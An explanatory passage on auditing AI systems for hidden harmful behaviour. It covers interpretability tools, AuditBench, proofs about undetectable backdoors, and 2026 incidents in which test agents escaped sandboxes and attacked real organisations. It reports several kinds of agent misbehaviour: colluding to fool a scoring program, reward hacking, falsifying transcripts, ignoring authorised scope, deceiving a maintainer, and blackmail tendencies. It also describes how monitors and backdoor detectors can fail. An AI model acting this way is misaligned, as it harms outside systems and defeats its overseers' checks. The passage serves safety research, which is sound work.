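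ARC wants to watch training because the finished weights may not reveal enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them would be hopeless, but an observer who had followed the training could still have recorded each piece of structure as it appeared. Watching training requires the developer's cooperation and a new tool that runs throughout, so it would not help an outside auditor who receives only the finished model.

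The ARC researcher who wrote about anomaly detection also wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate. He thought that a good example in a simple setting would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

Another difficulty is that all the results above assume that inputs follow a known formula. Nobody has a formula for the requests that people send to an agent, so developers would have to learn their distribution from samples. The researcher considers this acceptable because training may have shaped a model to look good to its testers, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data to fool them. That argument is weaker for an agent that reads web pages and messages, because some people write these to mislead it.

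## Looking inside large models for signs of harmful behaviour

Nobody can yet explain a large language model well enough to calculate its failure rate from its weights. Auditors can still look inside one for warning signs, such as evidence of deception or of a goal that nobody gave it. These signs may reveal a danger that no test has triggered.

### Why a harmful ability should leave traces

In his 2018 essay, Christiano gave a reason to expect such signs before a malign failure, in which a system skilfully pursues a goal nobody intended. Training makes a network intelligent only by adjusting what its parts do on the training data, so a part that is never active on that data cannot become intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use parts that are also active in training, where they happen to produce good behaviour. An auditor could therefore study the model on ordinary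 training data, without having to find the situation in which it fails.

Suppose the file-managing agent erases its activity logs only when nobody is monitoring it. To do this, it has to work out whether anyone is monitoring it. If it also works this out during training, when someone always is, an auditor might notice and ask why. This argument does not apply to benign failures, which need no skill and may leave no signs beforehand.

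One reader objected that the argument assumes AI systems will not generalise well beyond their training data. Christiano replied that he assumed only that every intelligent part of a model does something during training, and the reader accepted this. But a capable model uses its general planning ability all the time, so an auditor learns very little from seeing it at work. The auditor has to find what would turn that ability to a harmful purpose, and a model that reasons well might not work that out until it is in use and encounters evidence that nobody is watching.

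The traces might also be too faint to detect. In a discussion of Christiano's wider plans, a critic imagined an agent that devotes 99% of its thinking to acting exactly as a trustworthy agent would and 1% to considering whether and how to turn against its developers. The critic thought that only a complete understanding of the agent would expose the 1%.

Training a model on what these tools reveal carries a risk Christiano warned of: only the failures people cannot understand will remain. Suppose a tool recognises nine of the ten ways a model could represent deceiving its user. Training the model until the tool no longer detects deception could leave a model that represents it in the tenth way, which the tool does not recognise.

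### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

As a language model processes or generates text, each layer produces thousands of numbers for every token. The tools below turn this internal activity into something a person can interpret.

A linear probe reduces them to a single score,

*w* · *a* + *b*,

where *a* is the list of numbers and *w* and *b* are fixed. Researchers record the activity on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and choose *w* and *b* so that the score separates the two groups. The probe then takes so little computation that it can check every token. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried probes on sleeper-agent models like those described earlier. Some of the probes came from nothing more than a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" or "no". They ranked cases with the trigger above cases without it more than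 99% of the time, although the researchers had not used the trigger to build them. The researchers cautioned that planting the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect.

A probe can find only what its designers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is less restricted because it learns its own dictionary of directions, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and rewrites the activity as

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

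Training penalises both the error in this sum and the use of many directions at once, so most of the *f*ᵢ are zero for any given token. Researchers, or another language model, then label each direction by reading the texts that activate it most. The labels are guesses, and the sum leaves out some of the activity, which may matter.

A probe may respond to something that merely tends to accompany deception. Steering tests cause and effect by adding a direction to the model's internal activity or removing one, as Angell and colleagues did with refusals. If removing a direction changes what the model does, the direction probably matters, though the change could also come from general damage to the model.

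An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Its answers are easy to read, but an auditor needs a separate way to check that they are true.

### Finding a planted behaviour

To test such tools, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and challenge investigators to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game like this with four teams in 2025. The researchers had trained a model to believe that the programs scoring its answers in training had certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model exploited these biases and hid that it was doing so.

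Three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. Because the successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model, the game did not show how much the internal tools contributed.

People who know the answer cannot play again, so it is hard to compare tools this way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested it on 56 models. Each was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty.

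The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing a model with that behaviour. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, some only by having them imitate evasive answers and others by penalising confessions as well. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions give 56 models.

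The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and a judge counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The agent had 16 runs on each model with each tool.

With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful added tools had another language model write many varied prompts and collected the target's responses, without looking inside the target. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the target continued raw text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when it had to continue a reply whose opening words the tool had chosen.

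The table shows how the five internal tools changed the success rate, on average, compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitating evasive answers | About +1 |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing as well | −3.5 |
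| Conversations | Penalties for confessing as well | −3.8 |

Activation oracles and one type of steering helped most. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall. Steering the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on them. On the hardest models, in the last row, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

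Some tools had large effects on particular models that the averages don't show. One model, trained on documents, opposed AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two prompting tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped to expose this, but having the model write the user's messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue about what to investigate.

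Some of the weakness came from the investigating agent. One model cheated at programming by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A better agent might learn more from the same tools.

Questioning a model is not always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a separate 2025 auditing game in which investigators who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

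AuditBench may also be easier than a real audit. Its models were trained narrowly, and earlier work found that such training changes a small and fairly readable part of a network. A tendency that emerged gradually throughout training might be more spread out. Every model in the test had a behaviour to find, so the results do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

### Reading the words a model is disposed to use

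Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool that lists the words a model's activity makes it more likely to use, now or later. They call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ they calculated

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*,

where *h*_ℓ,*t* is the activity at that layer for token *t*, and *h*_final,*t*′ is the activity at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first alters the second. The average covers 1,000 texts, so it reflects what the activity usually leads to rather than its effect in one context. Multiplying new activity by *J*_ℓ, and then applying the model's usual step for turning activity into words, gives a ranked list.

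In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed words such as "leverage", "threat", "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to artificial scenarios. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

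Behavioural testing alone had not revealed this tendency, and the experiment is strong evidence that inspecting a model can reveal things that testing misses. Removing 28 directions may have disturbed more than the model's recognition of the test, so the 7% is not a failure rate for the unaltered model. The model still declined on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs.

The lens also showed warning signs during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. After failing to find a bug in some software, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan. It listed "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

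Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models with planted faults, which bear directly on Christiano's argument. In the model from the 2025 auditing game, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the prompt asked for 17 times 23. They never appeared for a normal model. The other model had learned to cheat on programming tests, and words such as "fraud" and "secretly" appeared as it began to answer ordinary programming requests, though its behaviour looked normal. So a harmful tendency can leave traces on inputs that do not trigger it. But the second model showed no such signs outside programming, and in both cases the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know them would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list made up mostly of words like "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

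Finding nothing harmful with the lens is only weak evidence that a model is safe. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers also found that models can carry out routine computations without the activity that the lens detects, and they suggest that a well-practised harmful behaviour might work the same way.

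### Internal evidence in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic now examines the internals of new models when it audits them. For Opus 4.6, it tried sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and attribution graphs, which show how internal features contribute to an output. With the later Claude Mythos Preview, it found that suppressing the model's representations of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in other recent models.

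The finding about Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, is more relevant to agents. In tests, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic reported that its internal analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it took them. If so, some of the harm was not simply a mistake. An agent that deletes a folder while internally representing the deletion as forbidden needs a different fix from one that confuses two folders. The finding is not evidence of a hidden plan, however, because the model was still trying to do what the user wanted.

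Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, concluded that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties. It compared Opus 5 with the more capable Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that it was less certain of one of its risk judgements because of disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, rather than because of evidence from their internals.

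A critic of the card for another model, Opus 4.8, praised its candour but argued that some of its reassuring conclusions rested on evaluations that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt. Internal evidence has the same problem. Researchers can use steering to test a sign of deception that a tool has found, but they have no similar way to check whether a tool that found nothing missed something.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

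A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor if certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The paper proves separate results for investigators who can only query the model and for those who can read its weights.

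The result about queries covers any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. The altered classifier reads part of its input as a message and part as a digital signature, and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Only the holder of a secret key can make a valid signature, so nobody else can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This is true even for someone who has the weights, because checking a signature does not require the key. That person might, however, notice that the classifier checks signatures.

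The result about weights is stronger but covers far fewer networks. It applies to two types of network with one hidden layer, in which the hidden layer's weights are random and training sets only the output weights. One type computes the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)),

where *x* is the input, the *g*ᵢ are lists of random numbers and training chooses the *w*ᵢ. A dishonest trainer can choose the *g*ᵢ so that the product of each with a secret list *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the input then moves every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign, just as cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. The whole sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

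To anyone without *k*, the *g*ᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the difference would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Some modern encryption is secure only if these problems are infeasible to solve. The proof for the other type of network, which uses ReLUs, depends on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data. Both proofs apply even to an investigator who can see all the weights and the training data and use any method that runs in a reasonable time.

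On these assumptions, no efficient method can detect every backdoor in every network. The theorem does not show that a harmful tendency arising from ordinary training would be equally hard to detect. It also does not settle whether anyone could hide a backdoor so well in a typical deep network, where training changes all the layers.

Later papers have extended the result. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem for trained image classifiers. Under its assumptions, no efficient test can tell the altered network from a clean copy with random noise added to some of its weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers some language models, but relies on a way of scrambling programs that Choudhary and colleagues consider impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent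 Space* (2026) describes a language-model backdoor whose trigger an investigator cannot feasibly find even with the weights, though they might still detect that the backdoor exists. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger kind of concealment, which would hold however much computing power the investigator had.

### Removing a backdoor or catching its trigger

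Developers may not need to find a backdoor to defend against it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the noise added in randomised smoothing can cancel a trigger if the developer knows how large a change the trigger makes. But an attacker who knows how much noise the developer will add can design a trigger that survives it. Further training is also unreliable, because the original trainer can build the network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged.

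*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) goes further, presenting a method that removes every backdoor from a model without detecting any. The method works if the correct answers roughly follow a function made up mostly of a few wave-like patterns. This may be true of some classification tasks, but it would be hard to argue that it is true of everything a file-managing agent should do.

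ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that a defender can also check each new input as it arrives to see whether it is the trigger, instead of checking whether the model has a backdoor. ARC studied this as a game in which the attacker alters a model so that it differs from the original on a share ε of inputs, and the trigger is chosen at random.

The defender can train several new models, each on a separate sample of the suspect model's answers, and take their majority answer on each input. If ε, the fraction of answers that were altered, is one in a million, a sample of 100,000 answers will contain no altered ones about 90% of the time. Most of the new models will therefore resemble the original, and an input on which the suspect model's answer differs from the majority is probably the trigger. ARC proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can reliably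 detect the trigger only if ε is small compared with one divided by a measure of the model's complexity, which for neural networks is similar to the number of parameters.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that, with limited computing power, defence against backdoors is impossible for types of model complex enough that their workings can be scrambled.

ARC doubts that the voting method would work against a model that became deceptive by itself. Such a model's own reasoning, rather than a random trigger, would determine when it turned on its developers. New models trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions, but notes that most trained networks are already largely unreadable to people. It places more hope in watching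 the training, as it does for its estimates.

### Whether interpretability can certify safety

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that it would be unacceptable for humanity to remain ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would be likely to reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He wanted developers to use interpretability as an independent test of models trained by other means. Training a model directly on what the tools report would spoil the test, so he advised against it, as Christiano's warning also suggests.

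Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, took a less hopeful view a month later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He did not expect any current method of studying a model's internals or behaviour to give high confidence that a very capable model was not deceptive. Tools such as sparse autoencoders leave part of a network unexplained, and failing to find deception does not show that there is none. He still recommended interpretability as one of several safeguards.

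How much an extra safeguard adds depends on whether it misses the same models as the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 30%. If the errors are independent, 6% of deceptive models will get past both. If the probe misses every deceptive model that the tests miss, 20% will get past both, the same as with the tests alone.

Nanda and Amodei both later described narrower roles for interpretability. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards methods it could test on practical problems. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still argued that looking inside a model could help predict its behaviour in situations that nobody can test. But he presented this as one defence alongside better training, monitoring of models in use and legislation.

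The evidence so far favours Nanda on certification. On AuditBench, internal tools were less useful on models trained more strongly against confessing, and a model hiding something dangerous is likely to be at least as hard to audit. Amodei's claim that internal tools can find what tests miss has better support, since the experiment with Sonnet 4.5 revealed a willingness to blackmail that 180 ordinary runs had not. Even if Anthropic meets its 2027 goal of detecting most problems, it could still miss a catastrophic one.

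## What deployed agents did, and how developers now argue for safety

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of real organisations while the two companies were testing the agents' hacking ability. The test environments were supposed to be sealed off from the outside world. The developers had relied on this isolation much more than on evidence about how the agents would behave without it.

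### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. During the test, the company switches off some of the usual safeguards to see the model's full ability. It considered this safe because each agent ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access and no intended way to contact the other agents.

In July 2026, agents got past these barriers. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised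 message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, because the flaw they had to use did not allow a break-in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it.

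### The warnings OpenAI already had

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

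On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service that supplied them with software. The company repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages. Much the same had happened with the repaired Go programs, which stopped the known attack but lost to a new one.

OpenAI also searched its training records after the incident and found that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. One agent had to make a post on a website show a particular update time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

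OpenAI could therefore have predicted the incident from the training records and monitoring it already had. Tools for studying a model's internals would probably have added little, because the agents described their plans openly in their written reasoning. An automated search like those described earlier might have found that a single agent would cheat on an impossible task. It would probably have missed what hundreds of agents could do together, because such searches usually test one agent at a time with simulated tools.

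Most of the statistics in earlier sections assume that runs are independent, and the attack also broke that assumption. On 11 July, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems. A tester who had run each agent alone might have seen no such attack in thousands of runs. The resulting bound of 3/*n* would have been valid for isolated agents but not for agents that could recruit one another.

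### What the agents believed

The agents held a false belief about the scoring program. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. They thought they could not use these answers, because they expected the program to check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so METR concludes that the answers would have passed.

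This mistake helps explain why the agents kept looking for ways to cheat, but not why they were willing to attack another company. In the transcripts METR checked for this, agents often acknowledged that their actions were out of bounds, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another refused to take part, and a third decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

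METR's evidence has unusual weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the material. METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading account. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, making the record show one command when the agent had run another. The cases METR found were small experiments meant to fool the scoring program rather than people, but a failure detector that reads transcripts is unreliable if the agent can alter them.

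### Three break-ins by Claude models

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

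| Model | Runs | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company whose website had the same name as the fictional target, and took credentials | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was not |
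| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. This is a fair description of how each run began, since Claude's task was to attack and it had a false description of its surroundings. But the false description does not explain what Opus 4.7 did once it had recognised a real system. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which at best explains its behaviour in those two.

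Mythos 5 is a harder case because it kept its false belief despite good evidence against it. It wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the computers' date was in 2026. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short whatever it believed.

Research on evaluation awareness has mostly been concerned with models that recognise a test and behave better than they would in use. Here, models took the real world for a test and behaved worse. Suppose an agent mistakes a real situation for a simulation with probability *b*. Its failure rate in use is then

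*b* × *r*ₛ + (1 − *b*) × *r*ᵣ,

where *r*ₛ is its failure rate when it believes it is in a simulation and *r*ᵣ its rate when it believes the situation is real. An agent that never attacks systems it believes are real, but attacks half of those it believes are simulated, will still attack one real system in 2,000 if *b* is one in 1,000. Making tests more realistic, the usual remedy for evaluation awareness, could increase *b* if agents learn that convincing details are no sign of a real target.

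Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent, a set of 1,000 would contain no such run 96% of the time. But four of the six came from one scenario, in which a fictional company happened to share its name with a real website, so this rate is a poor guide to other scenarios. Checking the network connection before testing would have been far more useful than running more tests. Reading the logs sooner would also have helped. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three within two days of starting to look.

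### When the environment is not isolated

A proof about what an agent can do inside a sealed environment would still have been valid, but it would not have applied to either company's incidents because the environments were not sealed.

At Anthropic the assumption was false from the start, and a routine check could have shown this. At OpenAI, the agents made it false by searching until they found weaknesses nobody had known about. The chance that such a barrier fails depends on the agent it contains, so years of experience with weaker agents provide little evidence that it will hold against a stronger one. OpenAI now recommends that organisations continually use their own AI agents to try to break their defences. This is a search for failures in the environment and, as with any such search, finding nothing may mean only that the search was too weak.

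### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. It ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges, using seven models. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

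Some agents sent malicious files to real people or planted hidden instructions intended to manipulate AI coding tools. In the most serious case, according to Scientific American, a Mythos 5 agent targeted the maintainer of a software project, who rejected its code. AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

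Unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. The Clopper–Pearson 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 15%, assuming the runs were independent and had the same failure rate. But the rate clearly differed between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5. If AISI divided its runs evenly between the models, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about half of its runs.

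These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use because the task was to hack something, there were only two challenges, and safeguards included in customers' versions were switched off. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task when they had the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI devised this test after the incident to look for behaviour it already knew about, so the test may overestimate the protection against new kinds of attack.

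### Stopping a release and approving one

Tests can also prevent harm as intended, if developers act on the results. For example, internal tests might show that a new model does not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

A developer can decide to hold the model back knowing only that such failures exist, without knowing how often they would occur in use. Approving a release is harder because it requires evidence that failures are rare enough. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a model could improve on it and still not be safe enough.

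OpenAI had also learned from the July incidents what to look for. Tests based on those incidents can catch a known type of failure in a model that displays it openly, but passing them is much weaker evidence about types of failure that nobody has seen yet.

### What a safety case has to establish

Engineers in older industries often have to set out the whole argument for a system's safety in one place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones and gives the evidence for each, so a critic can point to the claim that fails.

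*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. The attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to include development. The model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so a safety case limited to released products would not have covered that model.

For a hacking test with the safeguards switched off, the main claim would be that the test will not seriously harm anyone outside it. The table lists three claims that could support that claim, and how well each held up in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

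| Supporting claim | Kind of evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach outside systems | Tests of the sandbox, or a proof about it | False at both companies |
| The agent would not attack real systems if it could reach them | Tests of behaviour and internal evidence | False for most of the OpenAI agents on the message board and for Opus 4.7 |
| Staff would notice an attack in time to stop it | Monitoring | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack a week after it ended, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incidents |

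Proof could contribute most to the first claim. A small program that blocks every outgoing connection is much easier to verify than a complicated service that lets some through. After the incident, OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing connections from these environments. As with the file monitor, a proof would still depend on every connection passing through the program.

The evidence for the second claim is weaker because the claim concerns what a model would do in a situation its developer hopes will never arise. Anthropic bases its judgements of alignment risk partly on tests and partly on the study of model internals, and the disclosures about cybersecurity tests made it less certain of one of those judgements. A safety case should change in this way when an incident contradicts one of its claims.

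The third claim depends increasingly on monitoring what agents write as they reason, and OpenAI plans to do more of this monitoring. It would probably have worked in July, when the agents wrote explicitly about deceiving the scoring program. METR suggests they may have written this openly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning. If developers began to penalise the plans they found through monitoring, agents might learn to stop writing them down. Christiano saw the same danger in training against transparency tools.

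As with behavioural tests and probes, combining these safeguards helps much less if they fail for the same reason. An agent's determination to pass an impossible test might cause all three to fail, since it gives the agent a reason to escape the sandbox, ignore limits and falsify its records.

Outside investigators can check whether a developer has understood such causes. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes address the root causes. METR estimated that this could take weeks or months. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and those questions were outside the agreed scope. OpenAI paused a large training run after the incident and restarted it under new safety requirements on 28 August,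 two days after METR published its findings.
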